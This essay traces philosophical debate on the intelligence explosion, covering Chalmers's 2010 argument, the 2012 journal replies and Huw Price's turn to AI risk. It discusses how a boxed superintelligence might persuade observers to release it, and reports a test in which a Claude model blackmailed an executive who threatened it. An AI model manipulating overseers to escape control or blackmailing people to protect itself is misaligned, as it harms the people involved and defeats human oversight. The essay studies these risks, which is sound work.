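Chalmers's first reason for studying the intelligence explosion was practical, since it would be among the most important events in the planet's history. It might cure every known disease and end poverty, or it might end the human race and lead to an arms race between machines. He wrote that even a small chance of such an event makes it worth asking what form it might take and whether people can influence the outcome.

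His second reason was philosophical. To judge whether an explosion is possible, we need to know what intelligence is and whether a machine could have it. Whether it would be good depends on how intelligence relates to values, and whether people could take part in the world that followed depends on consciousness and personal identity. Philosophers had argued about these questions for centuries with little practical consequence, and Chalmers thought they might become matters of life and death.

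Chalmers called academic resistance to the idea "a shame" and suspected that its speculative flavour was to blame. He listed a few academics who had taken it up, including Bostrom and Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. He wanted to state his main themes more rigorously and bring them to philosophers and scientists, and did not claim that they were new. If the argument has numbered premises, an opponent has to say which one is false, and readers can then judge what else follows from denying it.

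In 2012 Chalmers suggested how much study the danger deserved. He thought a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. A hundred people is a modest number, and it does not put AI ahead of other causes. Chalmers did not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

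### The three premises

Chalmers sorts machines by three levels of intelligence. In his usage, plain "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
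2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, superintelligence will arrive "before too long". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the whole process might take a few centuries. Many who expected a singularity thought it would take decades, but Chalmers chose looser limits to make his premises easier to accept.

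A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a loss of interest and a ban. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. On his definition, the argument depends on a claim that a sceptic can deny, that people and their machines have the ability to produce superintelligence.

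For the first premise he relied mainly on the *emulation argument*. He argued that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A system that behaves like a human brain has human-level intelligence, so, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI.

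Philosophers had already attacked each step. J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do. Chalmers replied that Penrose still regarded the brain as a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes, and that engineers might build a device that uses them too. Searle's Chinese room suggested that an emulation might understand nothing, so Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of the argument. By that measure, a machine could outthink people without human emotion and irrationality, whose absence in machines was a blogger's reason for dismissing the singularity in Integral Options' *David Chalmers* (2010).

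Chalmers took more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical influences the brain. He is a kind of dualist himself, because he thinks conscious experience is something over and above the physical facts. But he saw little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy.

The emulation argument is weakest on timing. Chalmers pointed out that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. But simulating every particle in a brain might need far more computing power than anyone could build in a few centuries. His timetable therefore depends on a coarser simulation being good enough, and nobody in 2010 knew how much detail it could omit.

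He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. A sceptic might reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers claimed only that the argument made a reasonable initial case, and he admitted that every approach to AI had so far proved harder than its pioneers expected.

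The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, he noted, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. The emulation argument, which best supports the first premise, therefore does not lead directly to the second. Chalmers replied that emulated brains could run on faster hardware, work in large groups or be modified, and so help to find an extendible method. He also thought that engineers could probably improve any AI produced by programming, machine learning or artificial evolution. He may be right, but for the second premise to hold, systems that matched an average person would still have to overtake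 the most intelligent person within decades.

### When gains build on gains

The third premise is the intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought its most crucial assumption was the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

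If people have an intelligence of 1 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 1.1, the proportionality thesis implies that this machine can build one that scores at least 1.21. At that minimum rate, the third machine scores 1.331 and the *n*th scores 1.1ⁿ. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold gain, a figure Chalmers used as an illustration, the forty-ninth machine is the first to reach it, since the forty-eighth scores only about 97.

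The result is very different if returns diminish. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent better than its makers, the second 5 per cent better than the first, the third 2.5 per cent better than the second, and so on. The scores are 1.1, 1.155 and about 1.184, and they level off near 1.21, so no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent above the human level. Such machines might count as AI+, but they would fall far short of AI++.

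Even a much gentler decline would prevent the explosion. If each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10, 9, 8.1 and so on), the scores level off at about 2.65 times the human level. But Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for some class of machines that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. In this example, that takes 49 generations with no sustained decline.

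Chalmers's evidence was that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compared Alan Turing, whose greater ability led to the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. He also thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence.

The Turing example gives the thesis limited support. Turing worked with other people's mathematics and engineering, and designing a calculating machine is far from designing a mind better than his own. The point about evolution is stronger, but it concerns how far intelligence could exceed ours, and machines might find each improvement harder than the last. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. The example also relies on a scale for measuring intelligence, which nobody has. He conceded that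 the argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and asked only for a scale that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

The proportionality thesis leaves open how long each generation takes. If 49 generations must fit into thirty years, each has about seven months on average. Chalmers expected machines to work faster than people because they would run on faster hardware, and he considered an idealised case in which each generation doubles in speed. The first design takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and in theory infinitely many generations fit into four years. The forty-ninth machine would have to be designed in less than a millionth of a second, which is too short for any physical design process. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would eventually stop the process, but he doubted that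 the human brain was anywhere near them.

### What might stop an explosion

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restated the argument in terms of particular abilities. It requires one ability that amplifies itself and another, which people care about for its own sake, that improves along with it. Programming skill might amplify itself if better programmers can write programs that are better at programming than they are. If programming skill explodes and skill at scientific reasoning rises with it, scientific reasoning explodes too.

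The restatement shows three places where an explosion might fail. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively has little to do with other abilities. Machines might become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at science, war or making peace. Suppose that a hundredfold gain in some other ability requires a thousandfold gain in programming. If programming improves by 10 per cent each generation, that takes 73 generations, and if the two abilities are unrelated, no number of generations is enough. Chalmers considered the strength of such links an open question, but he pointed out that a good designer can build something with abilities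 the designer lacks. For example, skill at design will probably not make a machine happy, but it might enable the machine to create happy ones.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, prevent an ability from being used even though it exists. A disaster or a shortage of energy might do so, since most feedback loops in nature end when resources run out. People might also decide against building AI+, or the machines might decide against building successors that could threaten their interests. Chalmers thought such motives were the most likely obstacle. He did not expect a ban to hold indefinitely, though, and he had reason to doubt that one would even begin. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military or government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks, they mostly agreed that it would not, since a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built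 it first.

That answer came from one group of soldiers in a single discussion, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do. But it suggests that the most likely defeater could easily fail. If rival states each fear coming second, the work would continue even if most people wanted to stop.

### Giving machines the right values

Chalmers expected defeaters but could not count on them, so he asked how people might improve the chances of a good outcome. He divided possible precautions into internal constraints, on how a machine works, and external constraints, on its contact with people.

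One internal constraint is to build machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers saw these as a useful first step, but expected that someone would eventually build a more independent system. He thought a better precaution, if possible, was to reach AI+ by emulating or enhancing human brains, because the results would probably share basic human values, whose flaws people at least understand.

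If the first advanced machines do not come from human brains, their makers must give them values, and Chalmers saw problems with both obvious approaches. A machine built to fulfill human wishes might change those wishes to make them easier to satisfy. A machine built to value the same things as people might compete with them for those things. Leaving out a value could be as dangerous as choosing a bad one. He wrote that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a very powerful system that values scientific progress but is indifferent to human existence.

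This is close to the danger that Bostrom later described with his orthogonality thesis, but Chalmers was less confident that intelligence and values are independent. He contrasted David Hume's view that a perfectly rational agent can want anything with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational agent would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume but did not think the question settled. It is safer not to rely on Kant's view, because a builder who does so and is wrong may not get a second chance.

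Chalmers also addressed Robin Hanson's 2009 argument that it mattered more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. He replied that a system far more powerful than people would have little reason to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

Even good values might not last, because each machine would have to pass them on to the next, and a crisis might force a machine to create a powerful successor before it had got the values right. Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that a system and all its descendants would remain benign. Chalmers considered such a proof an ideal worth aiming for but did not expect there to be one for the first AI+. He suggested giving the earliest machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

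### The leakproof singularity

The external constraint was to build the first advanced machines inside a simulated world, where they could not act directly on ours. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". People would observe the machines and release them only if they seemed benign. They would not offer the machines "red pills", a reference to the drug that lets characters in *The Matrix* leave their simulated world.

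Chalmers argued in the paper that perfectly confining AI to a simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. A simulation that nobody can observe is useless, and anyone who observes it can be influenced by what the machines inside do. A superintelligence that knew about its observers could promise to cure diseases or work out exactly what would persuade them to release it. He therefore argued that people should also keep information from getting in, by not talking to the machines or giving them human texts, and by designing the simulated world with as few quirks as possible, since a quirk might reveal something about its designers. Even then, he thought, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still considered the method worthwhile for early systems, which might be safe to watch for a while.

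The precautions have drawbacks. A machine that knows nothing about people cannot be of much use to them, so people would have to relax the isolation at some point to gain most of the benefits. Commenting on Wood's account of the Summit talk, a reader named Martin Budden objected that intelligent beings raised in isolation would probably come to see people as jailers. Chalmers recognised in the paper that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide if the machines were conscious, and he suggested slowing it down instead.

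The plan also fits badly with the method Chalmers thought most likely to work. According to Wood, he discussed four ways to build ever more intelligent machines in his Summit talk and said simulated evolution was "where my money is". Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) likewise reported that he wanted to evolve AI from programs inside a simulation. But in the paper he warned that values were a particular worry with evolved systems, because creatures that evolved to reproduce are not especially likely to defer to another species. The method he favoured was therefore among the hardest to make safe, and he relied on isolation to compensate.

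### A place for people

Chalmers saw four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration with them. He preferred integration, which in the long run would probably mean uploading, or replacing the biological brain with a computer. Whether uploading is attractive depends on his original subject, consciousness, because if a computer cannot be conscious, a person who uploads has in effect died.

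To argue that an upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagined tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron had done. The person's behaviour would never change, and they would go on saying that they were conscious. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly when one neuron was replaced or fade without the person noticing. Chalmers found both much less plausible than consciousness remaining throughout.

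The argument is only as strong as the judgement that unnoticed fading is implausible. The person's reports could not show whether fading had occurred, because the devices would produce the same reports either way. Chalmers accepted that fading was logically possible. He was also unsure whether an upload would be the same person as the original, so he considered gradual replacement the safest method.

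### His forecasts and his later views

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within the next three decades, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He was more cautious than Kurzweil, who expected it by 2030, or Vernor Vinge, who had expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Their confidence often came from the steady growth of computing power or from early dates for emulating a brain. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

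When Chalmers spoke to Hayes in June 2026, he gave computing power a larger role. He recalled that neural networks had been popular when he was a student, fell out of favour in the mid-1990s and returned around 2012, when a network built by Geoffrey Hinton and his students classified images better than any earlier system. Its basic design resembled older ones. He said the big difference was computing power, and that researchers had needed to wait until they had enough of it. This is in tension with his 2010 view that hardware was a poor guide. He agreed when Hayes suggested that he expected progress to continue along the same lines. The three decades in his forecast run to 2040, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

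Since the release of ChatGPT, Chalmers has written and lectured on whether language models think or have experiences. WashU's *Q&A* announced one such lecture, "Can ChatGPT Think?", at Washington University. He told Hayes that most specialists believe current systems are not conscious, but that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure. A few decades ago, he said, he and his fellow students would have thought a machine that could converse like a person was conscious. Today people have another explanation for what such a machine says, which is that its makers trained it to imitate human text.

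He did not think that settled the question, and asked anyone confident that the systems lack consciousness to name the missing ingredient. In an article written a couple of years before the interview, he had argued that whatever ingredient someone names, nobody can be confident that consciousness requires it, or often that language models lack it. Some of the proposed ingredients have also become weaker objections. Early language models handled only text, for example, but newer ones process images and sound, and some can act on the internet or control robots.

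The interview also touched on goals, which were central to Chalmers's 2010 proposals. He described a test scenario in which a version of the language model Claude had the goal of protecting American competitiveness and blackmailed an executive who threatened it. Hayes suggested that the model might simply have recognised a familiar plot and completed it, and Chalmers agreed that this was another way to describe what happened. Both descriptions fit the blackmail in the test, but they imply different behaviour in situations that do not resemble a story.

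In the interview, he forecast that in fifty years people would very likely recognise some AI systems as conscious. He thought they would then look back and wonder whether they had treated earlier systems wrongly. The forecast about consciousness differs from his 2010 one, since a machine might match human intelligence long before anyone agrees that it has experiences, and it might never have them.

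## The replies to Chalmers in the Journal of Consciousness Studies

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, which show who was willing to discuss the intelligence explosion after a leading philosopher had written about it.

The guest editor, Uziel Awret, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that the idea for the collection came up at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. The plan was for philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists to write commentaries, and for Chalmers to reply. Awret received enough articles to fill two issues, many of them invited and others unsolicited.

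Awret introduced the singularity as an old idea that philosophers had only recently begun to discuss, and credited Chalmers with the first detailed philosophical analysis of it. He also stressed its connections to consciousness, personal identity and the relation between facts and values, so people could contribute without having a view on whether AI was dangerous.

### Who wrote, and what they thought

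In his reply, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. The others were eight scholars from fields such as economics, physics and psychiatry, two writers, and Carl Shulman, whom he listed as a researcher at the Singularity Institute. There were 28 contributors in all, and two of the articles had two authors. Chalmers also sorted the articles by attitude to the singularity. The table combines his two lists and puts Shulman's article with Bostrom under philosophy.

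| Chalmers's judgement | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly in favour (a singularity is likely) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sympathetic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Mildly sceptical | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wholly sceptical | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Not placed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are approximate and depend on how Chalmers read the articles. He called an article sympathetic if it leaned towards a singularity or merely discussed the possibility in a friendly way. Still, he counted no philosophers among those who thought a singularity likely.

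The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the four who expected a singularity, did not fear it, and called his article "Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity". Chalmers counted only three of the 26 articles as mainly about how to bring about a good outcome, those by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy and the economist Robin Hanson. The nine philosophers wrote mainly about whether a singularity would happen, or about consciousness, personal identity and theology, and hardly any of them took up AI risk.

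Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman system that would watch the world and stop anyone from building something more powerful until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent ordinary system first. Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI and concluded that people should never release one, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, since somebody would probably build an unconfined system eventually and it would be better if the first were benign. Both of Chalmers's replies assume that rival builders will not stop, as the cadets at West Point had expected.

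Chalmers judged that only three of the seven wholly sceptical articles, those by Drew McDermott, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky, dealt with his numbered premises in detail. Three of the others objected that intelligence is more than information processing. Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen the body, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that his premises did not equate intelligence with information processing, and that engineers could give a machine a body and a society if it needed them.

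Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that people would probably be able to simulate brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed a second century for the remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". His reply defends the possibility of human-level AI, but may mean that it will arrive later. If his estimates are right, the danger may be real but is much less urgent than one that might arrive within decades.

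### Shrinking improvements

McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that machines somewhat cleverer than people might not lead to superintelligence. In Chalmers's account of the objection, if successive improvements shrink exponentially, they approach a limit, so machines could keep improving forever without becoming superintelligent. Chalmers replied that his definitions excluded such a series, because they required each machine to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but, as Chalmers acknowledged, leaves open whether real machines would meet that requirement.

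Much depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the machines stay below three times the human level. If each later gain is 99 per cent of the one before, they level off at about 17,000 times the human level, and the sixty-fifth machine is the first to pass the hundredfold gain that Chalmers uses as an illustration. Both series have a limit, so showing that a limit exists does not settle the question.

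McDermott also argued that no method of improving machines can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only to get from a machine as smart as an average person to one smarter than everyone, and that a small extension would be enough. After that, he expected smarter machines to keep finding new methods.

Chalmers thought that speed and numbers could take machines close to superintelligence even if they were already running nearly the best possible programs. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. The example is less impressive than it looks, because the project also had to build factories and produce nuclear fuel, and faster thinking would not have shortened that work nearly as much.

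Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Awret's summary suggests that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander came close to doing so, since he held that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design such systems.

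Chalmers heard a more interesting challenge outside the symposium, from a teacher in the audience at a talk he gave at Berkeley. The teacher pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching too. A "superteacher", better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and there would be a "teaching explosion", but nobody expects such an explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the brain sets a limit. Machines may not have that limit, but Good's argument needs evidence about machines in particular, because reasoning of the same form gives an absurd result when applied to people.

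### What computers cannot compute

Selmer Bringsjord had already attacked belief in the singularity before the symposium appeared. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011) compares it with fideism, the view that religious belief rests on faith and not on reason or evidence. His symposium reply drew on the theory of computation. Ordinary computers, however fast, belong to a class that Turing described in the 1930s, and some problems are beyond all of them. For example, no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians can describe hypothetical machines that would solve such problems, but Bringsjord argued that a machine in Turing's class can never create one, so a series that begins with ordinary AI can never arrive at superintelligence.

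Chalmers replied that intelligence, in the usual sense, varies enormously within Turing's class. If human brains belong to it, so do those of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top. Chalmers added that if nature contains processes no computer can imitate, a computer that can act on the physical world might use those processes to build a more powerful machine.

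Bringsjord also argued that people can compute things no Turing machine can, which would prevent AI from matching them. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this. His reply to Penrose also applied here, since engineers could use the same processes that people do.

Chalmers's point about mice and Einstein seems decisive. A system could be far better than people at science, persuasion and war without solving any problem that is impossible for ordinary computers. The charge of faith does not fit Chalmers well either, since his conclusion allowed for defeaters, though it may fit people who are more confident. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers to stop discussing the singularity in the abstract because his own field had nearly reached it, and he cited programs he had designed. Chalmers advised caution because these programs existed mostly in theory.

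### Evolution and luck

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) had the clearest effect of all the commentaries on Chalmers's argument, because it weakened his appeal to evolution. They pointed out that every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Our existence could therefore be the result of extraordinary luck that engineers cannot count on repeating.

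They considered two ways of reasoning about this. The first uses the self-sampling assumption, the random-pick rule from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, on which our own evolution is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The second adds the self-indication assumption, on which your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers.

To show how the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions differ, Shulman and Bostrom imagined that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. A person who knows only this considers heads and tails equally likely on the self-sampling assumption alone, but considers tails a hundred times as likely if he adds the self-indication assumption. Applied to evolution, the added assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it arose by luck, which would outweigh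 almost any contrary evidence. They accepted that some readers would object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little observation.

Readers who reject the self-indication assumption need evidence that the selection effect does not distort, and Shulman and Bostrom found some in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses had these abilities, so their presence in octopuses is evidence that evolution can produce them without extraordinary luck. This evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems, which evolved only once, or the steps from an octopus's abilities to a person's.

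Shulman and Bostrom also doubted that people could simply rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years' worth of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but they could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

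Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the octopus evidence counted. But he concluded that his case should rest mainly on emulating the brain and only secondarily on the evolutionary argument.

### Whether other subjects matter more

McDermott thought it was a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity, because environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important danger. Daniel Dennett thought people should worry about the internet instead. His commentary, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), praised the "sweet reasonableness" of Chalmers's paper but was mostly about consciousness. In a passage that Goebel (2024) quotes in *Dualism (5)*, Dennett wrote that thinking about the singularity distracts people from their dependence on a fragile network, and asked how many banks, hospitals and governments had a plan for the network's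 collapse.

Chalmers replied that a subject can be less important than another and still be important. In the same reply, he suggested that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity would justify a hundred researchers.

Someone who is 98 per cent sure that Bringsjord's argument works, and who would otherwise give a singularity an even chance, still arrives at 1 per cent. If one singularity in ten would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, or seven million expected deaths in a population of seven billion. A hundred people working for forty years do 4,000 years of work. If they reduce the danger by a thousandth of its size, they save 7,000 lives in expectation, or nearly two for each year of work. If they reduce it by a hundred-thousandth, they save 70 lives, or about one for every 57 years of work, and many of them might do more good as doctors.

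Chalmers did not claim to know how much the thinking would help, and wrote that nobody could make a reasoned judgement about it without first doing "a good bit of thinking". This is a good argument for having a hundred people make a first attempt, but a weaker one for having them continue if they make no progress.

Dennett was not persuaded. In 2015, answering the website Edge's question about machines that think, he compared the singularity to an urban legend and counted Chalmers, with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, among its "illustrious converts". He thought the real danger was that people would give "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence. That is also a danger from AI, and Chalmers's reply applies to it too, since some people can study it while others study the risks from highly intelligent machines.

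### Willingness when asked

Awret solicited most of the commentaries, so the symposium is mainly evidence of who would write about the singularity when a colleague asked them to. It is weaker evidence of how many philosophers would have chosen the subject themselves, and no evidence of how many declined. Some contributors also already knew the subject or the paper. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for more than a decade, and Chalmers (2010) thanked McDermott, Shulman and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter for comments on the paper.

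Some contributors, such as the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, accepted the invitation but kept to their own subjects. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) granted the premise of superhuman AI for the sake of the essay, and agreed that a realistic possibility of AI that threatened human existence would be "serious cause for concern". He then drew on Wittgenstein and Buddhism to ask whether a machine might escape the human habit of dividing the world into self and other. Jesse Prinz, one of the philosophers Chalmers called mildly sceptical, used Bostrom's simulation argument to predict that our creators would probably destroy us before we became superintelligent. According to Awret, he added that we have nothing to worry about.

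Several contributors later returned to the subject, which is a better sign of lasting interest. Susan Schneider, who had written her commentary on uploading with Joseph Corabi, reprinted Chalmers's paper in 2016 in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy: From Time Travel to Superintelligence*. Awret reprinted it the same year in *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us?* The science fiction writer Damien Broderick, another contributor, co-edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection on uploaded and machine minds. It included a chapter by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had said in 2009 that Chalmers read too much science fiction.

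In 2012 Dennett had called thinking about the singularity an imprudent way to spend time, but in 2019 he debated the subject with Chalmers before an audience in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Philosophers were still disputing the intelligence explosion in 2024, when David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University published *Against the singularity hypothesis* in *Philosophical Studies*.

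## Huw Price: from the philosophy of time to newspaper essays on AI

Huw Price had no background in AI when he began to write about its dangers. In *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*, he told a Cambridge colleague that he had planned to become a pure mathematician until the philosopher Hugh Mellor encouraged him to change his mind. In 1977 he went to Cambridge to write a thesis on probability with Mellor, and later spent much of his career in Australia.

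Physicists and philosophers of physics knew Huw Price for *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996), a book about why time seems to run in one direction. In it, he argued that people who try to explain the direction of time often assume it without noticing, because they remember the past and act on the future. He asked them to imagine how the world would look from outside time. A profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he later helped to found at Cambridge, lists him as director of the University of Sydney's Centre for Time from 2002 to 2012.

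His other main interest was pragmatism, which he understood as approaching a philosophical idea through the practical role it plays in people's lives. One of his examples was Mellor's attempt to explain why creatures in our situation naturally talk about past, present and future, without supposing that the world itself is divided that way. Price later treated the word "intelligence" similarly.

### The taxi in Copenhagen

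In late summer 2011, on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, Price attended a conference in Copenhagen and shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases caused nearly a quarter of deaths in the United States in 2011, so this was a very high estimate. In a University of Cambridge feature, Price says that Tallinn felt this way in his "pessimistic moments".

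Price already knew of Good's intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so urgent, let alone someone who had succeeded in software. Tallinn's career showed that he understood computers, which was a reason to listen to him. But it gave Price little reason to believe his figure, because building Skype did not require knowing how minds work or how machines might come to match them.

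Price did not name the conference, but it was almost certainly *Setting Time Aright*, a meeting on the nature of time held from 27 August to 1 September by FQXi, an organisation for research on the foundations of physics. It began on a ship from Bergen and ended in Copenhagen. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote in a blog post, *FQXi conference 2011* (2011), that the organisers had joined forces with people planning a similar event. As a result, neurobiologists, psychologists and several people interested in AI attended alongside the physicists and philosophers.

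Tallinn spoke on 30 August, and Hossenfelder described the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and he feared that it would wipe them out. Hossenfelder expected creating such an AI to take much longer, because a machine would have to run as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also thought that a really intelligent species would see that life is precious and not destroy it without a reason. She did not see why human extinction should bother her if something more intelligent took over and nobody suffered in the transition.

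A reader of Hossenfelder's blog replied with the example of software in a paperclip factory that becomes cleverer than people and still aims only to make paperclips. Hossenfelder answered that such a system would learn to keep a diversity of things around it, because diverse systems cope better with disturbances. By that reasoning, the machine would keep whatever variety helps it make paperclips, which might not include people. She admitted that she was not taking the subject very seriously, though she told another reader that Tallinn had raised a good point.

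Price took more interest. He already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had warned for years about dangers from new technology, and he thought he could act as a "catalyst" between Rees's circle and Tallinn's. This led to the Cambridge centre. Price also noticed that the chair he was about to take was named after Bertrand Russell, who had spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons.

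In early 2012 Price told Crane about Tallinn's fear that a machine able to rewrite its own code could quickly cause an ecological catastrophe, and said he was "not at all convinced" himself. But he expected AI to become, in some senses, much smarter than people within a century or two, and believed people should think about that change well in advance. From the beginning, he argued that the danger deserved study without claiming that disaster was likely.

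### The suspicious package

In August 2012 Price and Tallinn wrote the essay *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Price and Tallinn (2012) attribute most of the case for concern about AI to unnamed "pessimists", and at the end recommend Chalmers's 2010 paper to readers who want a thorough analysis.

Price and Tallinn first argue that human-level AI is within reach. Sceptics of AI pointed to the field's long record of broken promises, as sceptics of flying machines had done before the Wright brothers. But birds had already shown that flight was possible, and brains show that intelligence can fit in a space the size of a skull. Price and Tallinn describe the human level as a fixed bar and the progress of computers as a rising curve, and write that the two "seem destined to intersect".

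AI could improve rapidly and still level off below human intelligence, so the reason for the improvement matters. Price and Tallinn cite Moore's law, by which the computing power on a chip doubles about every two years. If that continued, computers would close a thousandfold gap in about twenty years and a millionfold gap in about forty, so even a very bad guess about the size of the gap would not change the date much. But this argument covers only computing power, and Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software.

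On software, Price and Tallinn list tasks on which machines had beaten people, from chess to handwriting recognition. Including driving was generous in 2012, when experimental self-driving cars still had a person at the wheel. Success at many separate tasks does not amount to general intelligence, and they concede that nobody knew how far existing algorithms were from human thought.

The essay's next premise is that some tasks matter more than others. Machines that beat people at chess hurt only the pride of grandmasters, but machines that write better programs than people could take over the direction of technological progress, which would then move at computer speed. This repeats Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and the essay adds no new evidence for it.

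Price and Tallinn, like Bostrom, see no reason to expect such machines to share human values or to hate people. The machines might be indifferent to people, as drivers are to insects on the windscreen. They point out that gorillas are going extinct mainly because people control the environment in ways that harm them, and only rarely because people wish them ill.

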